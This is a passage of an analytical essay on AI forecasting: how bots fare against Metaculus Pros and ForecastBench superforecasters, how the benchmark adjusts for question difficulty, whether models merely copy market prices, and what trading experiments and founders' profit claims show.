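| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |

The two surveys covered somewhat different groups, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Still, bots built around the autumn findings on caps and base rates showed little benefit by spring. Metaculus tested 33 features in the spring survey and found none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The strongest correlations were with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (+0.42), checking similar questions and markets (+0.34), and web scraping (+0.33). Correlations also can't show the value of a practice that nearly every serious entrant already uses, such as averaging.

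Builders' own accounts suggest that elaborate reasoning schemes are not worth the effort. One builder came 20th in autumn with a simple bot, added several layers of aggregation and adjustment, and fell to about 63rd. That builder also suspects that the bot lost points on missed questions because a new rule stopped it from forecasting when it had found little research. Another replaced 13 specialised roles, among them a proponent and an opponent, with two models and did better than the season before. One of the most successful builders interviewed by Dhawka and colleagues put a great deal of work into research, but said that every attempt at something fancy did worse than letting the model forecast on its own.

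### Research in place of judgment

That division of effort fits an argument by the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models still could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks they are close. He still considers their judgment generally worse than people's, since they lack the feel for how things tend to go that comes from living, but he now thinks forecasting needs less judgment than he used to think. He argues that human forecasters often use judgment because the proper analysis would take too long. A model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis.

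His examples come from Preseen, an AI forecasting company he has been working with, so he has a stake in the matter as well as a close view of it. Preseen's system does research that few people would do for a single forecast. For one question, it read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's electoral board. For another, it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

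If de Neufville is right, a good forecasting score is weaker evidence of judgment than it appears. A model could match a superforecaster despite having worse judgment, by looking up what the superforecaster had to guess. Developers can check and reward finding and reading documents during training, so this kind of success would be compatible with the view that models do poorly without such checks. The Forecasting Research Institute makes a related point about ForecastBench, where AI systems first matched superforecasters on questions generated from data series, which reward looking things up.

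Better use of the same sort of evidence also produced better forecasts in the spring tournament. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, and the version that reasoned more won in every pair. The difference was large with GPT-5.1, which scored 11.3 points with more reasoning and 4.6 with less. These bots search for news before the model starts to reason, so the extra reasoning could not bring in more of it. All the pairs faced the same questions, so their eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent wins would be, and some of the gain may come from more careful reading or arithmetic.

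The WorldAtlas run supports the same conclusion, though it is only one example. The model already had the relevant facts when it estimated 65%, and it lowered the estimate to 28% only after working out what they implied about a website that somebody would have to update by hand. De Neufville could fairly reply that a more thorough system would have looked up how often WorldAtlas redraws its maps, leaving less to infer, but that system would still have had to identify this as the thing to look up.

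## ForecastBench: models against superforecasters

The main evidence that AI systems have caught up with elite human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2024. The institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, says no other benchmark compares AI systems with superforecasters. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, so the comparison with today's systems is indirect.

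### Two kinds of question

Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them, called dataset questions, from data series on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and facts recorded in Wikipedia. The other half, called market questions, come from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger give examples from September 2025 in *How well can large language models predict the future?* One dataset question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold the 400-metre individual medley record a month later. One market question was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of the month.

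A dataset question can require up to eight forecasts, for dates from a week to ten years ahead, while a market question requires one. The leaderboard averages the two kinds separately and gives the averages equal weight. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, reports that 521 of the superforecasters' dataset forecasts had resolved by August 2026, but only 57 of their market questions. Each of those market questions therefore counts about nine times as much as each dataset forecast. Many of the 521 are forecasts on the same question for different dates, so they contain less information than 521 independent forecasts would.

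A new system joins the main leaderboard only after 50 days, because early rankings depend heavily on which questions happen to resolve first. Before then, usually after about ten days, it appears on a preliminary board that covers only dataset questions. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that board. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that three of them had fallen below the superforecasters by 13 April.

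The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters, who took part over nine days. Karger and colleagues drew 200 questions from the benchmark and gave each person 20 to answer alone. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them and forecast on more questions. Each question received at least three forecasts, and eight on average, and the benchmark scores the median. The researchers also surveyed 500 members of the public, who produced about 49 forecasts per question.

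### Adjusting for difficulty

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, the institute estimates how hard each question was. Murphy gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

For a market question on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the Brier penalty that the market price would have earned on the day forecasts were due. A question that traders got badly wrong therefore counts as hard. Suppose that Ana and Ben answer two market questions each:

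| Question | Market price | Outcome | Forecast | Forecaster's penalty | Market's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 10% | No | 20% | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Ana's second | 30% | No | 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Ben's first | 50% | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Ben's second | 60% | No | 50% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

Ana's average penalty is 0.065 and Ben's is 0.205, so Ana has a much better raw score. But the market's penalty averaged 0.05 on Ana's questions and 0.305 on Ben's, so Ana did 0.015 worse than the market and Ben did 0.10 better. Adding back the average difficulty of all four questions, 0.1775, gives Ana an adjusted score of 0.1925 and Ben 0.0775, or 56.1 and 72.2 on the Brier Index.

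Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty and chance. Forecasters who took part in more than one round make scores from different rounds comparable. Suppose an older AI model averages 0.15 on a set of 2024 questions where superforecasters average 0.12. On a 2025 set, the older model averages 0.18 and a newer one 0.16. Because the older model did 0.03 worse on the 2025 set, the method treats those questions as 0.03 harder. The newer model's score is therefore 0.13 on the 2024 scale, 0.01 worse than the superforecasters' score.

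The older model is the weak point in this calculation. If its knowledge had gone out of date by 2025, part of the 0.03 came from the model getting worse, so the method overstates the difficulty of the new questions and makes the newer model look better than it is. The institute limits this problem by dropping models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. No single model can then link July 2024 to 2026, so the comparison has to use a chain of models, and each link adds some error.

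The institute tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. This is reassuring, but a simulation can only include problems its designers thought of. Dominus checked the real data for another possible problem. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market when the market is unsure, so a set of unusually uncertain questions could inflate someone's adjusted score. Correcting for this would improve the superforecasters' market score by only 0.0006.

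Adding back the average difficulty makes scores shift as more questions resolve, because that average changes. On their 57 market questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, and this lead of 0.0173 has stayed essentially the same. But their published Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder. Anyone comparing a system's August Index with the superforecasters' April Index would wrongly conclude that the system was far behind.

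### The results from 2024 to 2026

In the July 2024 round, people and models answered the same questions, so their scores needed no adjustment. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, the public's 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The public's tiny lead over Claude came entirely from market questions. On dataset questions, Claude scored 0.138, already ahead of the public's 0.153 but well behind the superforecasters' 0.118.

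Models did especially badly when they had to judge two events together, such as whether the US stock market would reach a record high and the economy would also enter a recession. With such pairs included, the best model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076. The superforecasters had not forecast the pairs themselves, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their probabilities for the individual events as if the events were unrelated, which should have handicapped the superforecasters.

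By October 2025 the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had an adjusted score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081, though it had largely copied the market prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

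The institute then opened the benchmark to outside entrants. In January 2026 an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and Cassi's system were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute equated this gap to about one year of progress, since the best score had improved by 0.015 in the year before. By March its projected date for parity had slipped to March 2027. Switching from Brier scores to the Brier Index delayed the projected date to May 2027 with no new forecasts, because a linear trend in one measure is not linear in the other. Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged that these projections are fragile. They fitted the lines to a handful of leading models over roughly two years, and calculated the intervals on the assumption that progress will stay linear.

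AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026, and in late June Cassi's system passed them on market questions. In July the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity overall. This was within the March interval but much earlier than its central estimate.

| Date | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (unadjusted) | 0.096 | 0.122 | 0.026 |
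| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| March 2026 | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.017 |
| October 2026 | 68.9 on the Index, about 0.097 | 68.8 on the Index, about 0.097 | about 0.001 |

Differences between adjusted Brier scores are more informative than the scores themselves, because subtracting one score from another cancels out the average question difficulty. For example, the superforecasters appear to get worse after October 2025, although they made no new forecasts.

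In the latest available figures, from October 2026, Harford puts ordinary language models, without special tuning, at just over 61, a little below the public's 62.8. Many models had overtaken the public a year earlier. The results probably differ because those earlier models had market prices, while the ordinary models had neither market prices nor search tools.

### Why "indistinguishable" does not mean equal

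The July announcement is based on p-values. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated how often, if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would leave the system at least as far behind as it was. It reports p-values of 41% for Cassi, 16% and 15% for two entries from xAI, and 14% for Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject the assumption of equal accuracy only when the p-value is below 5%.

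Failing to reject equality is weak evidence for it. With only three questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable, because only an enormous difference would be detectable. A p-value of 15% corresponds to an observed deficit of about one standard error. The 95% interval then runs from a deficit nearly three times that size to a lead almost as large as the observed deficit. To show equality, the institute would need to choose a margin too small to matter, perhaps one Index point, and show that the whole interval fits inside it. The July post claims only that the results fit parity better than they fit AI being ahead.

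Cassi's lead on market questions is just as uncertain. In August it scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Dominus gives a 95% interval for how far the superforecasters beat the market price on their 57 questions. On the Index, that interval runs from about 72.6 to 79.6, and Cassi's score is well within it. If a few outcomes in 2024 had been different, the superforecasters could have been clearly ahead or clearly behind.

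The parity claim is still supported by more than a test that found no significant difference. In 2024, the same human forecasts were more accurate than the best model's, with a p-value below 0.1%. That test was more sensitive because both sides had answered the same questions, but it shows that the human sample is large enough to detect a gap of 0.026. The estimated gap has since shrunk almost to nothing, and systems from three developers score close to the superforecasters.

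These were also live forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* had earlier claimed parity for a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but on two rounds that had already resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* did not treat that result as conclusive and called for live tests. ForecastBench is one such test, though it lacks a large and recent set of human forecasts.

### Good Judgment's objections

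The most persistent critic of the parity claim is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses. It would lose sales if clients decided software was as good, but it also knows more than almost anyone about how superforecasters work, so its objections deserve to be considered on their merits.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published a week after the parity announcement, objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with human forecasts from 2024. The institute lists this problem first among its own caveats and says that its extrapolation grows less reliable over time. The age of the human forecasts is a less serious problem than the chain of models needed to connect the two sets of questions. Two years are unlikely to have made unaided superforecasters much better, although those who now work with AI may have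 improved.

The company also objects that the superforecasters worked under time pressure and without teams, when research on superforecasting shows that teams beat individuals. In April it said that they did not work in teams. In July it changed this to "largely alone", which is more accurate because the second half of the exercise allowed discussion. A basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 superforecasters on each question, twice ForecastBench's average, and assigns people to challenge the group's reasoning. It also lets forecasters update as news arrives. The shortage of people and time in ForecastBench probably favours the machines, but the lack of updating does not obviously do so, because neither side can update its forecast on a given question.

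A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one model with the median of a crowd is unfair. This was a good objection to the 2025 results, because the superforecasters' score is that of their combined forecast. It applies less to Cassi and xAI, which combine several forecasts of their own. The benchmark therefore compares a small, hurried group of experts with a system that also combines several forecasts, and it cannot show whether that system would beat a well-organised team.

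### What the questions reward

The objection most relevant to judgment is about the choice of questions. Dataset questions reward looking things up, and developers can prepare for them because their templates and sources have been public since 2024. Good Judgment argues that its clients rarely need such forecasts and instead ask about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks, where there is little data. The institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, so it treated Cassi's lead on market questions as the more important result.

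But market questions vary in how much judgment they require. Good Judgment points to two that the institute had given as examples: whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past goals and temperature records are a strong guide to both. Dominus adds that about half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Nearly any sensible forecaster will do well on those, so the other half must provide most of the evidence for distinguishing good judgment from ordinary competence.

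The rates of improvement are more encouraging for the models. Bastani and colleagues found that models without tools or market prices were improving by 0.036 a year on market questions. On dataset questions, the best models were improving by 0.020 a year. If models progressed more slowly where judgment mattered more, they should have improved more slowly on market questions. But they started much further behind on those questions, and early gains are usually the easiest.

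Good Judgment says that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in its own client work, though the sample is small. In July it also cited professional forecasters' large lead over bots on Metaculus, but that evidence is now out of date. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead in summer 2026 was only 0.26 points per question, well within what chance could produce.

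### What superforecasters expected

Superforecasters had discussed many of these problems before any system reached parity. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and superforecasters. In the wave it published in February 2026, it asked when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2033.

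The superforecasters thus predicted the earliest date for models to overtake them. Even that prediction now looks too cautious, although no system had beaten their overall score as of October 2026.

Many who expected models to beat the superforecasters early did not think it would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects their reasons, including the old baseline and the number of questions about weather, sport and finance. One respondent noted that with several systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. This is a good point about any single winner. By August 2026 Dominus counted 527 sets of forecasts with enough resolved market questions to analyse, and the best of so many will usually have been lucky as well as skilful. Chance is a weaker explanation for why systems from several developers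 scored close to the superforecasters.

Good Judgment chose which comments to quote, and not all of them belittle the benchmark. Another superforecaster thought matching the group's median would be very demanding, because it takes excellent calibration and restraint across many odd types of question. That forecaster expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" for AI. The leading systems became statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters less than five months after the survey was published.

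### The next human round

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of values. Harford wrote in October that it was still gathering human forecasts, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December. After talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans. His source for ForecastBench was the July announcement, which supports "equal" much better than "beat".

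The new round would do more than reset the clock, which is all Good Judgment expects of it. If people and current systems answer the same questions, the institute can compare their raw scores directly, without the chain of models that is the weakest part of the present claim. A larger group would also narrow the margin of error. The new round will not answer the complaint about subject matter unless the questions change too. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing public contest on questions that real decision-makers choose, with people and machines both free to update their forecasts. It ended its July reply by asking for takers.

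## Whether models judge for themselves or repeat the market

On ForecastBench's main leaderboard, each market question comes with the crowd's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. A model can submit that number without making its own estimate, and it will score well because crowd forecasts are usually accurate.

Some models plainly repeated the market. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. In October 2025 it still led on market questions, although several newer models had joined since its release. A model that copies the market can be only as accurate as the market, so a newer model that also copies will face the same limit. Among entrants that saw prices, the best scores on market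 questions were improving by 0.015 a year, less than half the rate for models that did not see them.

### What a copied price earns

In August 2026 the pseudonymous analyst Dominus worked out what a pure copier would score, using 423,396 resolved forecasts on market questions and the benchmark's public code. Anyone who submitted the market price on the due date would have an adjusted score of zero, or an Index of 72.3 after adding back the average difficulty, then 0.0769. But entrants see an older price, and ten days of news makes a difference. On the questions where Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding this gap of 0.0076 to the average difficulty gives the copier's score:

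(1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) × 100 ≈ 70.93

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| A copier of the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| A copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

The top two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its simple models on the same questions with and without the market price. Seeing the price helped in 29 of 30 runs. The models did little better than someone who always answers 50% when they couldn't see the price, and even when they could, they would have done better to repeat it unchanged. These models could not search for news, so they could correct the traders only with general knowledge, which the traders presumably had too. The experiment therefore has little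 bearing on Cassi, which does search.

Dominus also tested whether each of 527 entries was more or less accurate than the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The test used the market price on the due date, which no entrant was given, so Dominus is not quite right to describe the 442 as worse than the price they were handed. An entrant that copied that older price exactly would also tend to fail the test. The copier's score of 70.93 is a better guide to how many entrants added nothing, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

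Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. However, 90 of the 527 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if all 90 had been exactly as good as the market, about two would have come out significantly ahead by luck. Dominus replies that Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction because other people had already singled them out. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the institute recruited as its benchmark in 2024, but less so for Cassi, which the institute singled out in July for coming top of the same leaderboard.

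A forecast close to the price may not be a copy, because two people who independently think something is very unlikely will both say about 2%, and many market questions are that lopsided. Dominus found one anonymous entry with 67% of its forecasts within half a point of the market, but outside entrants do not publish their prompts, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone how that entry worked. A system whose prompt left out the price might still find a more recent price by searching. Looking up the price on the due date would add 1.3 Index points, which would still leave 4.3 points to explain for Cassi.

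The superforecasters also had the market price for all 90 market questions in their set, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their comparison with Cassi is fair in this respect, since both started from the market price and probably improved on it. Copying the price cannot fully explain Cassi's score, but it could explain most of it, and the same is true of the superforecasters.

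### Interest rates at the Federal Reserve

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The newspaper ran the system on past meetings, with controls on the model's knowledge cutoff. According to a summary by Good Judgment, which competes with such systems, the AI performed as well as the market but no better.

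The system's written reasons suggest why. For the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, its listed starting points were Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that turns futures prices into probabilities. The newspaper concluded that the system "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

The superforecasters did better in September 2025. They held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90% before it converged. Their advantage was small under the Brier score, where the penalty when the event happens is 0.0064 for a forecast of 92% and 0.0121 for a forecast of 89%. Their forecast was also risky, since a logarithmic score would have given them an infinite penalty if they had been wrong. The AI's dip shows that it was not simply repeating the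 market, although it departed from the market in the wrong direction.

There is stronger evidence that the superforecasters' advantage is real. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30% more accurate than futures on the Fed's decisions in 2024 and 2025. But the Fed has only eight scheduled meetings a year, and market forecasts of its decisions leave little room for improvement. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi, a US prediction market, outperformed professional forecasters on these decisions. When a market keeps favouring the right outcome, forecasters can beat it only by being more confident, and a dozen or so meetings are too few to show whether that extra confidence was justified or lucky.

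Good Judgment's better example is from March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices shifted sharply to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. The superforecasters had seen no sign of this from the Fed and barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI anchored to market trackers cannot do this, because its forecasts will move whenever the market does.

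That is a reasonable prediction about a system that treats the market as its main evidence, but nobody tested an AI in that episode. A fair test would now be difficult because current models have been trained on text about what the Fed did next. "Cannot" is also too strong, since a developer could hide the market from the system or have it make a forecast before looking. Using a market price is often good judgment, as the superforecaster who endorsed 36% evidently thought. The AI fell short in the Financial Times test because it did not find the occasions when the price was wrong.

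### Trading as a harder test

A model that copies the market price gets a good forecasting score but makes no money by trading. A contract that costs 50 cents to buy might sell for only 48 cents immediately afterward, so a trader who agrees with the market loses the difference. To make a profit, a model has to disagree with the price and be right by more than the cost of trading.

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. One of them was an early version of Grok 4.20, which had tied for second place on ForecastBench that January. By 6 February it was up 15.5%, after 17 straight days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in a single session when several related bets settled against it, and it finished down 20%.

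This was mostly a test of weather forecasting, since between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on questions such as the day's highest temperature in New York. The models had basic web search but no specialised weather data, and they were probably trading against people who had it. More research was not associated with better results.

The models also traded on Polymarket for four weeks, choosing their own markets, and lost an average of 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues put the average Kalshi loss over the same weeks at 22.6%, but their account figures show that more than half of the Kalshi losses had come by 14 February, so the real difference is smaller. The models also traded less on Polymarket, and one made no trades. Grok 4.20 made 18 trades, won 71.4% of the bets that settled and lost 1.85%, while another model won 10.5% of its bets and almost broke even. A win rate means little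 without the prices, since a trader who pays 80 cents for contracts that pay out $1 71% of the time loses an average of 9 cents on each.

Models have not done well in other markets either:

- *Cryptocurrency.* *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, each run by an AI agent with its user's real money, trading 12 joke currencies for 21 days. Neither these agents nor those on a successor system showed any ability to predict which way prices would go. Joke currencies may offer little to predict, and users supplied much of the strategy.
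- *Shares.* *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) separates returns that come from owning shares while the market rises (beta) from returns beyond that (alpha). No agent had significant alpha, and a simple rule that follows the trend made more than any of them. The agents picked out the right kind of news, but too late to profit from it.

The share-trading study appeared in November and includes GPT-5.6, so old models alone don't explain its result. However, its agents read public news and prices, and many professionals in that market do the same faster.

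Losing money is also weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed prediction-market trades with the same forecasts, changing only the rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk. The results improved materially, though the sample was modest. A good forecaster can therefore lose money by betting too much on related events, as Grok 4.20 did in February. The trading results are still evidence against any claim that an ordinary model with a trading account and a search tool can beat the market.

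### How far to trust the founders

Some people who build specialised systems say their systems can beat the market. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported claims from two founders. Preseen's system had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch was reportedly beating the stock market by 25%, with a portfolio balanced so that a general rise in shares would not help it, and had reportedly beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins.

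Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, believes both. He points out that people who extrapolate AI trends had long expected something like this in 2026 or 2027. That expectation makes the claims plausible but doesn't verify them, and the post includes no trading records.

Luck is a weak explanation for the Kalshi result, but it can't be ruled out. If every bet is fair, a trader who starts with $35 has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of reaching $2 million, whatever their strategy. But if a million people tried, we could expect at most about 17 to succeed without any skill, and we would be more likely to hear about them than about the people who lost. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money.

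If the profits are real, as they may well be, these systems can find wrong prices, which a model that only repeated the market could not do. They need not have better judgment than a superforecaster, because much of their advantage may come from working quickly and repeatedly. Alexander notes that a person might spend hours finding and analysing one mispriced contract, then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A system can do this in hundreds of markets every week.

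An AI system's profits also depend on whom it bets against. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most people on the site end up betting against professional traders. An AI system that trades alongside the professionals may be profiting from careless bettors. Alexander asked the Kalshi winner whether he could multiply his money by as much again. The winner said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest.

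A full record of trades, with the price and time of each, would settle most of this if it included the losing accounts. Until someone publishes one, the claims are a reason to take specialised systems seriously, but they are weaker evidence than results from a public tournament.

### When a model improves on a price

A model can be worse than the market and still know something the market does not. Suppose the price is 50% on every one of a set of questions, and a model always answers 0% or 100% and picks the right side seven times in ten. Its overconfidence makes it the worse forecaster of the two, but mixing it with the price beats both:

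| Forecast | Penalty when the model is right (70%) | Penalty when it is wrong (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 60% market, 40% model | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) gives the general rule for mixing a model's forecast with the market price. Let e be the market's error (price minus outcome) and d the model's disagreement (its forecast minus the price). The best weight on the model is −E[de]/E[d²], where E denotes an average over questions, and the mixture's Brier score is then lower than the market's by E[de]²/E[d²]. In the example, E[de] is −0.10 and E[d²] is 0.25, so the weight is 0.4 and the gain is 0.04. The model helps when it tends to disagree with the market in the direction of the truth. A model that copies the price exactly never disagrees with it, so it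 adds nothing to the market, however good its own score is.

They tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four small open models that saw neither prices nor news. Each question already had a forecast, which came from a market or a crowd for most questions and from a statistical model for the rest. The best language model had a Brier score of 0.0946, about 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Yet combining the existing forecasts with the four models' answers lowered the score to 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement.

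The gain was close to zero on Polymarket and about ten times larger on Manifold, where people bet play money. Across markets and crowds, the combined weight on the models fell from 20% in the quarter of questions with the fewest participants to 3% in the quarter with the most. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that models may have less to add when the crowd is large, though questions with many participants may differ from those with few in other ways.

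Better systems seem able to add information that even busy markets' prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* reports a test of a system that searches for news, using 1,610 questions from liquid markets, where there is enough trading that a single bet hardly moves the price. The system was slightly less accurate than the price, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, was more accurate than the price alone.

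When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the market price, the value it could add to a mixture of forecasts fell by about half. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) reports a more harmful effect in forecasts of company earnings. Anchoring the models to analysts' consensus raised the share of their forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%, but moved the forecasts further from the earnings companies later reported.

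The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies bets on whether executives will use particular words in a call with investors. Models gave better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt told them to treat the market price as a baseline and evaluate it against the evidence, and combining those forecasts with the price improved accuracy further. A model that sees the price can therefore still add information to it, at least when it also has relevant text to consider.

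None of these gains is large, and the main one needs confirming. Tiwari and colleagues found an improvement of about the same size on a later set of 1,173 held-out questions, but its 95% interval included zero. The questions were also about past events, so some models' answers may reflect outcomes in their training data despite the safeguards. But these were small models with no access to news, and stronger systems might well add more.

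Nobody has published this kind of measurement for the systems at the top of ForecastBench. The benchmark's organizers already run their own simple models with and without the market price. They could ask Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind to do the same with their systems, blocking prediction markets from searches in the runs without the price, to measure how much the systems' accuracy depends on other people's forecasts.

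## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus gives bots and its Pro forecasters the same new questions in the same season, whereas ForecastBench has to compare today's systems with people who made their forecasts in July 2024. Metaculus has run these tournaments since 2024, as part of a programme it now calls FutureEval. A season lasts about four months, and developers compete for $50,000 in prizes, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. In spring 2026, the questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March.

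### The rules of the match

Metaculus described the rules in most detail after the second quarter of 2025. A new question opened every two hours, and bots had two hours to answer it. Ten Pros answered a random sample of the same questions. They had two days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and discuss the question in the comments. Metaculus kept the Pros' tournament private so that bots couldn't copy their answers.

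Most of these arrangements favour the human forecasters. Useful news can arrive within two days, after the bots have had to submit their forecasts, and discussion can catch a misread resolution rule. The Pros also have AI tools to speed up their research, although the Pros Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped them more. Good Judgment complained that its superforecasters were rushed and worked largely alone in ForecastBench, but that complaint does not apply here.

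Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts, but bots and Pros can still search the rest of the internet. If they find a Polymarket contract on the same event, they can start from its price. The matches therefore don't measure how well either side would do without other people's forecasts.

Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten. In spring 2026 there were 198 such questions and 173 bots. Ranking the bots on the questions both sides answered would have inflated the team's score by favouring bots that got lucky on those questions. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for binary questions and an average of the distributions for numeric ones, and calculates the head-to-head score between the two teams.

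### Six seasons of scores

A negative score means that the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
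| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value |

If the Pros gave 60% to something that happened, the bots would score −20 for giving it 49%, and −1.25 for giving it 59.3%.

The early seasons show how easily results from a hundred or so questions can mislead. Molly and Liptay's *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* (2025) was subtitled "Bots Are Closing The Gap" on the basis of a 2.4-point change, although each season's interval extended about 10 points either way. Metaculus headlined its next report "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". Metaculus acknowledged in its account of the second quarter of 2025 that the bots' true score might have been about −15 all along.

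The bots were probably getting better during that time. Metaculus kept entering a simple GPT-4o bot, which fell from 4th place in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth as stronger bots joined. But the questions also changed. The two 2024 tournaments used only binary questions, while the 2025 ones added numeric and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly. Metaculus also suspected that the Pros had improved with practice.

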